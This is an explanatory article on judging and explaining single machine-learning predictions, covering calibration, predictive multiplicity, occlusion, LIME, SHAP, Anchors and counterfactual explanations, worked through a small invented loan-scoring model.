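# Explaining and judging individual model predictions: perturbation, nearest neighbours and alternative labels

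## What does it mean to judge and explain a single prediction?

An instance-level explanation, also called a local explanation, explains why a machine learning model gave the output it did for one particular input, such as why it rejected a loan application or flagged a scan as suspicious. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) surveys local methods and gives the main reason for settling for them, which is that a model far too complex to summarise as a whole may still follow a fairly simple rule for inputs close to a given case.

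People wanted explanations of single predictions long before today's models. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had led to a diagnosis. A model that has learned from data has no such rules, only numbers, sometimes billions of them, so people have had to find indirect ways to work out what an output is based on. Their reason is usually practical. A loan officer or a doctor, for example, must decide whether to act on a single output.

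### A small loan model

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. Most classifiers compute a score for each label, a number between 0 and 1 that people often read as a probability, and choose the label with the highest score. Developers usually train a classifier rather than write its rules by hand. They give a learning algorithm a training set of past cases with their correct labels, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of cases the model labels correctly, on a test set kept out of training.

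The running example is an invented loan model with three yes/no features, each counting as 1 for yes and 0 for no: a steady job (J), no late payments (P) and low debt (D). From these it computes a repayment score:

s = 0.10 + 0.20J + 0.10D + 0.40JP

The label is "repay" if s is 0.5 or above, and "default" otherwise. The last term is a product, so it adds 0.40 only when an applicant has both a steady job and a clean payment record. The applicant in question has all three features and scores 0.80, so the label is "repay".

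This model is small enough to understand without help, which makes it useful for checking explanation methods. Anyone can see the whole formula and compare a method's result with what the model computed.

Models that handle text or images turn each input into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Inputs that the model treats as alike tend to have similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings can measure how similar the inputs are to the model. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to people.

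### Why a good average does not settle one case

Suppose the lender finds that its model labels 95% of test applicants correctly. That figure is an average, so the chance that a given label is right may be higher or lower. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are correct for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were correct for more than 95% of older patients.

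One might want a method that guarantees 95% for each individual. Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restated, show that no useful method can do this without assumptions about the data, because the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average when patients' features vary continuously. Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They proved that no method can provide this in a way that is essentially better than simply widening the ranges until they hold for 99.5% of patients overall. These results rule out guarantees that hold whatever the data look like. A judgement about one person can still be well founded, but it has to rely on some assumption, such as that similar patients respond similarly.

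Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, built an artificial dataset with half of its points in two outer clusters, each with its own label. The other half lay in a middle cluster where both labels occurred and could not be told apart from the input. The best classifier reached an accuracy of about 78%, but this average fits hardly any individual point, because a prediction is almost sure to be right in the outer clusters and has only about an even chance of being right in the middle.

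Their wider subject is predictive multiplicity, which means that many models can reach about the same accuracy while disagreeing about individuals. They proposed training a set of comparably accurate models and calculating a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models that choose the less popular label. The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If an applicant's ratio is near 0.5, the decision depends as much on the lender's choice of model as on anything in the application.

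How often equally accurate models disagree about a case depends heavily on the task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical image classifiers in batches of 50. Within a batch, the models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, a significance test found no difference in accuracy between models in the same batch, except for two models in one batch. Yet the share of cases on which the models in a batch disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one batch on blood cells, to 50%, for one on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound figure probably overstates how much equally good models disagree. Accuracy on that task differed by as much as 16% within a batch without the test finding a significant difference, which suggests that there were too few data to tell better models from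 worse. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a prediction is correct, since on some images all 50 models made the same mistake.

The score looks more promising than the average because the model computes it for the individual case. The usual standard for scores is calibration, a match between scores and frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explained that if a model scores 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 of them should be correct. They found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident, and that a simple correction with one adjustable number worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same standard to the confidence figures that language models give for their own answers.

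Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show whether a single prediction is correct. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, 724 of the 728 Portuguese answers with a score of 1.00 were correct. Since a score of 0.995 also rounds to 1.00, four errors are about what a well-calibrated model would make, but the rounded scores didn't distinguish those errors from the correct answers. Scores are still useful for deciding which cases a person should look at first, because a randomly drawn correct answer outscored a wrong one with a probability between 0.80 and 0.96.

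The applicant will either repay or not, and even in principle, neither outcome can show that 0.80 was the right probability beforehand. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that data can measure only the average outcome over a reasonably large reference class, a group to which the person belongs. Every applicant belongs to many such groups, for example people with steady jobs or people of a certain age, and these groups may have different repayment rates.

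### Correct, explained or sound

People who ask whether to believe an output may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

- Is this prediction correct? In the loan case, will the applicant repay? The answer lies in the world, and the lender may have to wait years for it.
- Why did the model make it? The answer lies in the formula and the applicant's three features, whatever happens to the loan.
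- Is the model sound in general? This concerns its behaviour over all the applicants it will meet, including kinds that were missing from the training set.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, similarly distinguished the true answer to the task, the model's answer, and the model's error, which is where the two differ. They observed that people differ in which of these they want to know. A loan officer mainly wants to know the true answer, while a rejected applicant may care more about the model's rule and its errors, because those are grounds for an appeal.

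Their main result is that an explanation derived from the model can improve a person's understanding of the model's rule, but cannot improve their understanding of the true answer or of the model's errors unless the person brings some knowledge of the task. An officer who learns that the score depended on the applicant's steady job understands the model better, but needs other information to suspect an error, such as news that the applicant's employer is about to close.

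Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If a model finds that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can trace the path to check. For a loan, a list of the features that mattered shows how the model reached "repay" but leaves it just as uncertain whether the applicant will repay. Their claim may be too strict as a general rule, because an explanation can at least expose a reason that the loan officer knows to be bad. But it does explain why even a perfectly accurate account of the model can leave someone no better at spotting its mistakes.

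The distinction between trusting a single prediction and trusting a model goes back to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the influential early paper that introduced the explanation method LIME. Trusting a prediction means trusting it enough to act on it, while trusting a model means trusting it to behave reasonably once in use. Either can be justified without the other, because a sound model will be wrong about some applicants and a model that has learned to rely on a meaningless cue will often be right.

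Test accuracy can miss the second problem completely. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on unedited newsgroup posts, and the other on a version of the same posts with many of the words that would not help classify texts from elsewhere removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on web pages gathered separately (57.3% against 69.0%). The held-out posts shared the quirks of the training posts, so using those quirks raised the classifier's test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that explanations could help expose such a model, but that a single explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and they proposed inspecting a varied selection of cases.

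### Trust, reliance and convincing explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues defined trust partly by what a person does. Later writers on human-AI decisions have mostly separated trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows Lee and See's earlier definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the act of following the system's advice. Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with records of people's decisions.

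The distinction affects how one reads experiments. Scharowski and colleagues cited two studies that set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the model's prediction and found that explanations raised trust. The other used a survey and found no effect. The results need not conflict if the studies measured different things. Attitudes and actions do differ in practice. In an earlier experiment that Scharowski and colleagues also cited, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. A loan officer who is short of time, for example, may follow a model without trusting it much.

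More reliance is not better in itself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies using what are now the common definitions. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. The officer over-relies by accepting the label "repay" for an applicant who then defaults, and under-relies by turning down an applicant the model correctly predicted would repay. Raees and Papangelis found no agreement yet on how to measure appropriate reliance, so figures from different experiments are hard to compare.

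We need a similar pair of terms for explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example was a text generator trained on human-written explanations and then attached to a model. It will produce reasons that sound right, but those reasons may not reflect the model's computation. In the loan case, "approved mainly because of low debt" would convince many readers, but it is not faithful, because low debt is a minor term in the formula and the largest term combines the job and the payment record.

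Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it loses something, and the practical issue is whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

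### Three ways to examine a prediction

A person who wants to look into a single output can start in one of three places.

- **Perturbation:** change or remove part of the input and record how the output changes.
- **Nearest neighbours:** find the training examples closest to the case, often by distance between embeddings, and see how similar they really are and what labels they carry.
- **Alternative-label check:** gather the evidence for a label that the model did not choose and compare it with the evidence for the one it did.

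Which methods a person can use depends partly on their access to the model and its data. Perturbation requires only submitting inputs and reading outputs, so a rejected loan applicant could in principle try it by filling in the form again with different answers. A nearest-neighbour search requires the training examples, and also the embeddings if it uses the model's measure of similarity. Lenders seldom share either. The alternative-label check can start from the case file alone, but comparing the evidence as the model weighs it requires access to the scores.

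## Which parts of the input does the prediction depend on?

If a perturbation lowers the score, the prediction depended on the part that changed, at least for this input and this kind of change.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods that work by removing parts of an input. They showed that three choices define each method: how it removes a part, which output it tracks (often the score for one label), and how it summarises the results. For the loan model, removing a feature can mean changing it from "yes" to "no". The methods then differ only in how they summarise the results, which is enough to give different answers.

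### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion removes a single part, records the change in the score, puts the part back and moves on to the next. The attribution of part i is

aᵢ = score of the full input − score of the input without part i

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early test of whether an image classifier is responding to an object or to its surroundings. The test covers one area of the picture after another with a grey square and tracks the output. If the score for a label drops, the covered area was evidence for that label, and if it rises, the area was evidence against it, perhaps because it showed something else. The resulting map of scores depends on the size of the square, since a small one may leave most of an object visible and a large one covers several things at once. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes, from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90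 pixels, and recommends 35 × 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

In the loan example, removing the steady job lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.20, removing the clean payment record lowers it to 0.40, and removing low debt lowers it to 0.70. The attributions are therefore 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. They add up to 1.10, although the applicant scores only 0.70 more than someone with three "no" answers. The excess comes from the term 0.40JP, which occlusion counts twice because removing either feature makes it zero.

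Occlusion can also miss words that matter to the prediction. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the classifier needs only one of them to label it positive. Deleting either word alone may change nothing, so both get an attribution of zero even though the label depends on them.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, removes random combinations of parts of the input and then fits a simple formula to the resulting predictions. The procedure has five steps.

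1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, table columns or patches of an image. Describe the original as a list of 1s, one for each part.
2. Make many variants by switching randomly chosen parts to 0, meaning removed.
3. Submit each variant to the model and record its score.
4. Weight the variants so that those closest to the original count most.
5. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the 1s and 0s, to the recorded scores. The coefficients in this sum are the attributions.

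In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the model, x the original input, z a variant and z′ its list of 1s and 0s. L adds up the squared errors of the simple formula g, each multiplied by the variant's weight πₓ(z). Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit how many parts could appear in the explanation. D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

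The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so we can try them all. If σ is very large, all eight count equally and the best fit is 0.40J + 0.20P + 0.10D. This gives the applicant a score of 0.70, which is 0.10 too low, because a sum cannot reproduce the product JP. If σ is very small, only the applicant and the three single removals count, and the fit becomes −0.30 + 0.60J + 0.40P + 0.10D. This matches the model's scores exactly on those four inputs but assigns −0.30 to an applicant with three "no" answers, whose real score is 0.10.

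Both calculations are correct, but they describe neighbourhoods of different widths. A steady job counts four times as much as low debt at one width and six times as much at the other. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For the loan model that is about 1.3, which gives attributions of 0.46, 0.26 and 0.10. Nothing about lending justifies choosing this width over another. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the width is particularly hard to choose when there are many features.

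Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of their method. First, the chosen parts of the input may not capture what the prediction depends on. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches in any combination will not reveal that the colour was responsible. Second, a weighted sum may fit the model's predictions badly even for inputs close to the original, so they suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

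The fit can be poor. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, applied LIME to a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. LIME's formula accounted for 54.5% of the weighted variation in the model's scores in the median case, and for less than half in a fifth of cases. The equal-weight fit to the loan model accounts for 84%. Someone who reads only the attributions cannot tell how good the fit is.

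One remedy is a more flexible formula. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees of yes/no conditions, which can represent "steady job and clean record" directly. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports that its replacement, HF-LIME, had consistently lower error than LIME on diabetes and wine datasets. However, a more flexible formula is usually harder to read than a short list of coefficients.

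### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a prediction, they divide the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among the applicant's features. Each feature's value is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time to the baseline.

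The loan model's three features can be added in six orders. A steady job adds 0.20 to the prediction if it is added before the clean payment record and 0.60 if it is added after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the job's average contribution is 0.40. The clean record adds nothing before the job and 0.40 after it, which averages 0.20. Low debt always adds 0.10. The three averages sum to 0.70, which equals the difference between the prediction for the applicant and the prediction for the all-"no" baseline.

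The general formula gets the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For a steady job, the formula gives ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.60 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.40.

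| Method | Steady job | No late payments | Low debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| LIME, applicant and single removals only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| LIME, all eight inputs at the default width | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| LIME, all eight inputs weighted equally | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model predictions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions and the baseline must add up to the model's score. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its attribution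 must not fall.

This result is a strong reason to prefer Shapley values for dividing up a score. But we still have to decide what a missing feature means in order to define v(S), and a single number per feature is not a full description. The 0.20 for a clean payment record is an average of 0 and 0.40, so it doesn't show that a clean record adds nothing to the score of an applicant without a steady job.

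Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but a variant that keeps k of n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the baseline, so the fit has to match both exactly. In the loan model the other six inputs all get the same weight.

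LIME's equal-weight fit matches the Shapley values here only because the loan formula has no term that combines all three features. If the score were J × P × D, the equal-weight fit would give each feature a weight of 0.25, but each Shapley value would be 1/3.

### Anchors

Attributions don't show how far they apply beyond the input they explain. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labelled "This movie is not bad" positive. LIME gave "not" a positive weight, and a reader might wrongly expect the word to have the same effect in other sentences.

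An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the same label however the rest of the input changes. In the example, the rule is that the sentence contains both "not" and "bad". Two quantities describe a rule A:

- **Precision** is the probability that a variant satisfying A gets the same label as the original.
- **Coverage** is the probability that a variant satisfies A at all.

A rule counts as an anchor if the original input satisfies it and its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among qualifying rules, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage.

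Suppose all eight loan inputs are equally likely variants. With no rule, only two of the eight get the label "repay", so the precision is 0.25. Requiring a steady job raises it to 0.50, and so does requiring no late payments. Requiring both raises it to 1, with a coverage of 0.25. The two conditions together are therefore an anchor. Low debt is not part of it because, for an applicant who meets both conditions, debt affects the score but not the label.

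The choice of variants matters as much here as the kernel width does in LIME. If the variants came from real applicants, and 96% of those with steady jobs also had clean records, "steady job" alone would have a precision of 0.96 and would qualify, even though the model never approves anyone for a steady job alone.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it estimates the precision of the candidate rules from sampled variants of the input and keeps the best. It stops when the estimates show, at a chosen confidence level, that a rule has reached the precision threshold. Because the estimates come from samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that, for text, the standard code looks for the shortest qualifying rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, since coverage can take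 a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more inputs. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried anchors on a model that labelled real loans from the Lending Club website. For one applicant, a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the label "bad loan". For another, the anchor for "good loan" required a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Rules like these are easy to apply to a new case, but a prediction close to the boundary between labels may need a long rule that covers few cases.

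### What takes the place of a removed part

Most classifiers need a complete input, so any part that is removed has to be replaced with something. In tables, the simplest choice is a fixed baseline, such as the applicant who answers "no" to everything. LIME's usual method for tables draws a replacement that differs from the original value, so a yes/no feature always gets the opposite answer. Covert and colleagues argue that this method does not fully remove a feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value.

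Kernel SHAP fills in missing features with values from a background set of real cases and averages the resulting scores, so the attributions depend on who is in that set. Suppose everyone in it has a steady job, half have clean payment records and half have low debt. Their average score is 0.55, and the applicant's Shapley values become 0 for the job, 0.20 for the payment record and 0.05 for low debt. The job gets zero because it doesn't distinguish the applicant from anyone in the background set. Its earlier value of 0.40 was also correct, but it came from comparing the applicant with someone who had three "no" answers, which is why an attribution is hard to interpret without its baseline.

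Mixing values from different people can also produce implausible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Carrillo and colleagues raise this objection to changing strongly correlated features one at a time. An alternative is to average only over people who resemble the applicant on the features left unchanged. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, but they suggested simplifying the difficult calculation by assuming that the features are independent.

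Researchers disagree about which version is better. Covert and colleagues argue that only averaging over similar people is consistent with the standard rules of probability. However, this approach can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. If people with steady jobs usually have a phone contract, learning that an applicant has a contract raises their expected score, even if the loan formula doesn't use contracts. Filling in values independently gives the contract zero credit, but it tests the model on some unlikely people. Independent filling seems better for finding out what the formula uses, provided that the model's predictions are sensible on unlikely inputs.

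The way a feature is encoded can also change its attribution. Patel rounded people's ages to a few values before passing them to an otherwise unchanged model. With the coarsest rounding, into three bands of equal width, only 5.8% of the 120 people in the test got a different label. But for 94% of the 120, the label stayed the same while SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than repeated runs would normally explain. The model was receiving different ages, so this was not a malfunction in SHAP. The order of the features hardly changed, so a reader who wanted only the top three would have noticed nothing, but one who compared the sizes of the attributions could have reached a different conclusion.

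For images, common replacements are black or grey patches, blurring, and new content from a generative model. Blurring only partly removes large shapes such as mountains, which stay recognisable. For text, one can delete a word or replace it with another word or a placeholder such as "UNK". Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves a normal phrase with the opposite meaning, while a placeholder may produce a sentence unlike any in the training set. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) explains that LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, while Anchors treats each occurrence separately. If a review contains "good" twice and one occurrence is enough for a positive label, removing them one at a time would miss the model's dependence on the word.

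Replacing part of an input with something strange can itself change the prediction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumour". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The same shift towards "healthy" appeared across the dataset as more patches were blacked out, which suggests that the black patches themselves caused it. Without that comparison, the original content of those patches would look like evidence for a tumour.

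Possible remedies include filling the gaps with realistic content, retraining the model on inputs with missing parts, and redesigning it so that it can skip them. Realistic content can introduce new errors, and the other two options require modifying the model. Sridhar and colleagues instead applied a simple correction to the model's outputs, fitted on pairs of complete and masked inputs so that the corrected output for a masked input would match the model's label for the complete one. On eight medical datasets covering images, text and tables, the correction reduced the shift and often matched or outperformed retraining. But the target is still the original label even when the mask covers the tumour. The correction can therefore fix a general bias towards one label, but it cannot establish whether a particular change came from lost evidence or from the mask.

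### Why two runs can give different answers

LIME can try every version of a loan application, but an image divided into 50 patches has about a million billion versions. LIME tests perhaps a few thousand of them, chosen at random, so a second run tests different ones and produces somewhat different coefficients. Kernel SHAP has the same problem when it samples subsets.

Patel ran Kernel SHAP and LIME repeatedly on the same people, changing only the random selection. On a scale where 1 means that two runs rank the features identically, the median agreement was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The top three features typically stayed the same with both methods. However, Kernel SHAP had more resources, testing 60,000 inputs (1,500 subsets with 40 sets of replacement values each) against 5,000 for LIME.

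Patel recommends measuring how much an explanation varies between runs on an unchanged input before interpreting any difference between two explanations. This check requires only some computing time. It also changed the conclusions about LIME, because in four of Patel's six tests with rounded ages, the attribution for age changed no more than it did between two runs on an unchanged input.

LIME's consistency on images depends heavily on how the user divides them up. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied LIME to a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. With Quickshift, a standard way of grouping similar pixels, the average agreement between runs was 0.43. It rose to 0.93 with blocks of text and to 0.98 with a grid of 16 rectangles. Taking more samples improved agreement, and images divided into more parts needed more samples.

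A consistent explanation can still miss what the model relies on. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier research had found that classifiers often use them. When Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents using text blocks as the parts, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, another standard way of grouping pixels, the code made the top five in only five of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39th. SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it. Averaging over more runs would not fix this, because no run removes the code without also removing that background.

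Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, surveyed dozens of attempts to improve LIME. Several of them target the differences between runs:

- S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable answer needs.
- BayLIME combines the samples with prior expectations about the coefficients.
- DLIME replaces random variants with real training cases from the same cluster as the input.
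- GLIME changes the sampling so that variants stay close to the original.
- OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically, to balance consistency against how well the formula fits.

Some of these methods can make runs agree without making the explanation more accurate. A strong prior makes runs agree partly because it holds the coefficients near values chosen in advance. Fixing the random selection, which most software allows, makes every run identical but no more accurate. *ABLE* (2025) therefore treats stability and fidelity as separate requirements. An explanation should stay much the same under a new random selection or a little noise in the input, and it should match the model's behaviour near the case.

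It is hard to say which variant of LIME is best. Knab and colleagues found that code was unavailable for about half of the variants, and that many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. Someone who just wants to check one prediction can reasonably start by increasing the number of samples until repeated runs agree.

### Edits chosen to test a hypothesis

Someone who suspects that a prediction depends on a particular feature can test this with a few edits to the input. It helps to write down the expected result first, change only that feature and keep the input realistic. For a numerical feature such as income, one can try a range of values, keep everything else fixed and plot the scores. Carrillo and colleagues describe this as an individual conditional expectation curve. The curve can also include unrealistic cases if income is closely tied to other features.

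Suppose the loan officer suspects that the model ignores late payments. She changes the applicant's payment record from clean to not clean, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.40. If the model always gives the same score for the same input, this one result refutes her hypothesis.

An unchanged score is much weaker evidence than a changed one. If the officer makes the same edit for an applicant with low debt but no steady job, the score stays at 0.20. She might conclude that the model never uses payment records, when it uses them only for people with steady jobs. To support a claim that the model ignores a feature, she would have to change that feature for varied applicants and in combination with other changes.

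Ribeiro and colleagues, in their work on anchors, examined a system that answers questions about pictures. When they asked what animal was in a photograph of a dog, it correctly answered "dog". It gave the same answer when they changed the question to "What floor is featured in this picture?", and even when they asked about a toenail in a flowchart. For this photograph, the word "What" was enough to produce "dog" almost regardless of the words that followed.

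This shows that the original answer, though correct, did not depend on understanding the question. It doesn't show that the system ignores questions altogether, because it answered "white" when asked for the colour of the wall. The edit about the floor is more informative than the one about the toenail because someone might plausibly ask it. The toenail question has no right answer, and we may learn little from it about how the system handles sensible questions.

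When an edit changes the score unexpectedly, a control edit can help find the cause. If covering a suspicious mark on a scan lowers the score for "tumour", the control is to cover patches of the same size elsewhere. A similar drop each time would suggest that the covering itself lowers the score. A drop only at the mark is better evidence that the mark matters, though an edit still can't show why the model came to use it. The training data may be more useful for that. After LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in a text that a classifier had labelled "Atheism", Ribeiro and colleagues found that the word occurred in 22% of the training texts, and that 99% of those were labelled "Atheism".

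Even a clear result describes only the model's behaviour. Changing "no steady job" to "steady job" in the input shows how the score changes, but it doesn't show whether finding a job would make this person more likely to repay.

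## What small change would alter the prediction?

Testing a hypothesis with a few edits requires some idea of which feature to change. One can instead choose a different label and search for the smallest edit to the input that makes the model predict it. The edited input is called a counterfactual. A later section describes how researchers also use counterfactuals to test the reasons that language models give for their answers.

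*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactuals to people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this without understanding the model, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

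The occlusion results in the previous section show which single changes would alter the prediction for the loan applicant, who scores 0.80. Removing the clean payment record (score 0.40) or the steady job (0.20) changes "repay" to "default", but removing low debt (0.70) does not. Each of the first two changes is therefore a counterfactual. Neither feature alone explains the approval, because the model approves only people who have both. An officer who saw only one counterfactual could easily conclude that the other feature didn't matter.

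### How the search works

With three yes/no features, we can simply try every input. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues search for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x the original input, y′ the score we want and d a measure of distance. The first term penalizes missing the wanted score, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input. The number λ sets the balance between them. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the score is close enough to y′.

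Suppose that d counts the changed features and that we want a score of 0.40. Changing nothing gives a total of 0.16λ, because (0.80 − 0.40)² = 0.16. Removing the clean record gives a score of exactly 0.40, so its total is 1, for the one change. The total is 0.04λ + 1 for removing the job and 0.09λ + 1 for removing low debt. Changing nothing has the lowest total while λ is below 6.25, and above that the search returns the clean record. If we had asked for a score of 0.20, it would have returned the steady job. Someone who only wants to know what would change the label has no reason to prefer one target to the other, so the answer depends partly on an arbitrary setting.

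Wachter and colleagues ran the search with an algorithm normally used to train neural networks, which follows the slope of the score. This doesn't work directly on models built from decision trees, which are common in industry, because their scores change in sudden steps. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) replaces the steps with smooth approximations. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a neural network to imitate the original model and searches the imitation. Submitting the changed input to the real model is an easy way to check that a counterfactual works, but it is much harder to check that no smaller change would have worked.

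### What counts as small

The distance measure can matter more than the search method. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. For one white student with a below-average prediction, three distance measures gave these answers:

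| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, not scaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unscaled measure treats one point of grade average as equal to one point on the exam. Since grade averages vary much less than exam scores, this makes a huge change in grades look small, and the search returns an impossible average of 8.4. Scaling each feature by how much it varies among students solves the problem.

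Wachter and colleagues suggested the last measure in the table as a sensible first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged. Here the grade average stayed at 2.7, which makes the explanation simpler.

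This measure fails on the loan model. If more than half of all applicants give the same answer to a yes/no question, the median absolute deviation is zero, and we cannot divide by it. We could use the standard deviation instead. Suppose 90% of applicants have steady jobs and half have clean payment records, which gives standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5. Removing the job is then a change of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and removing the clean record is a change of 1/0.5 = 2, so removing the clean record gives the nearest counterfactual. If the percentages were swapped, removing the job would give the nearest one, even though only the other applicants had changed.

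### Which counterfactuals to show

Because choosing a single nearest counterfactual is partly arbitrary, Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people a diverse set in many cases. A diverse set also helps when the nearest counterfactual involves something the person cannot change. They started the search from several random points and kept the best result, but noted that the different results could also serve as a diverse set. Random starts don't guarantee that the set is complete, or even varied. For the loan applicant, a complete set would contain only two minimal changes, losing the job and losing the clean record.

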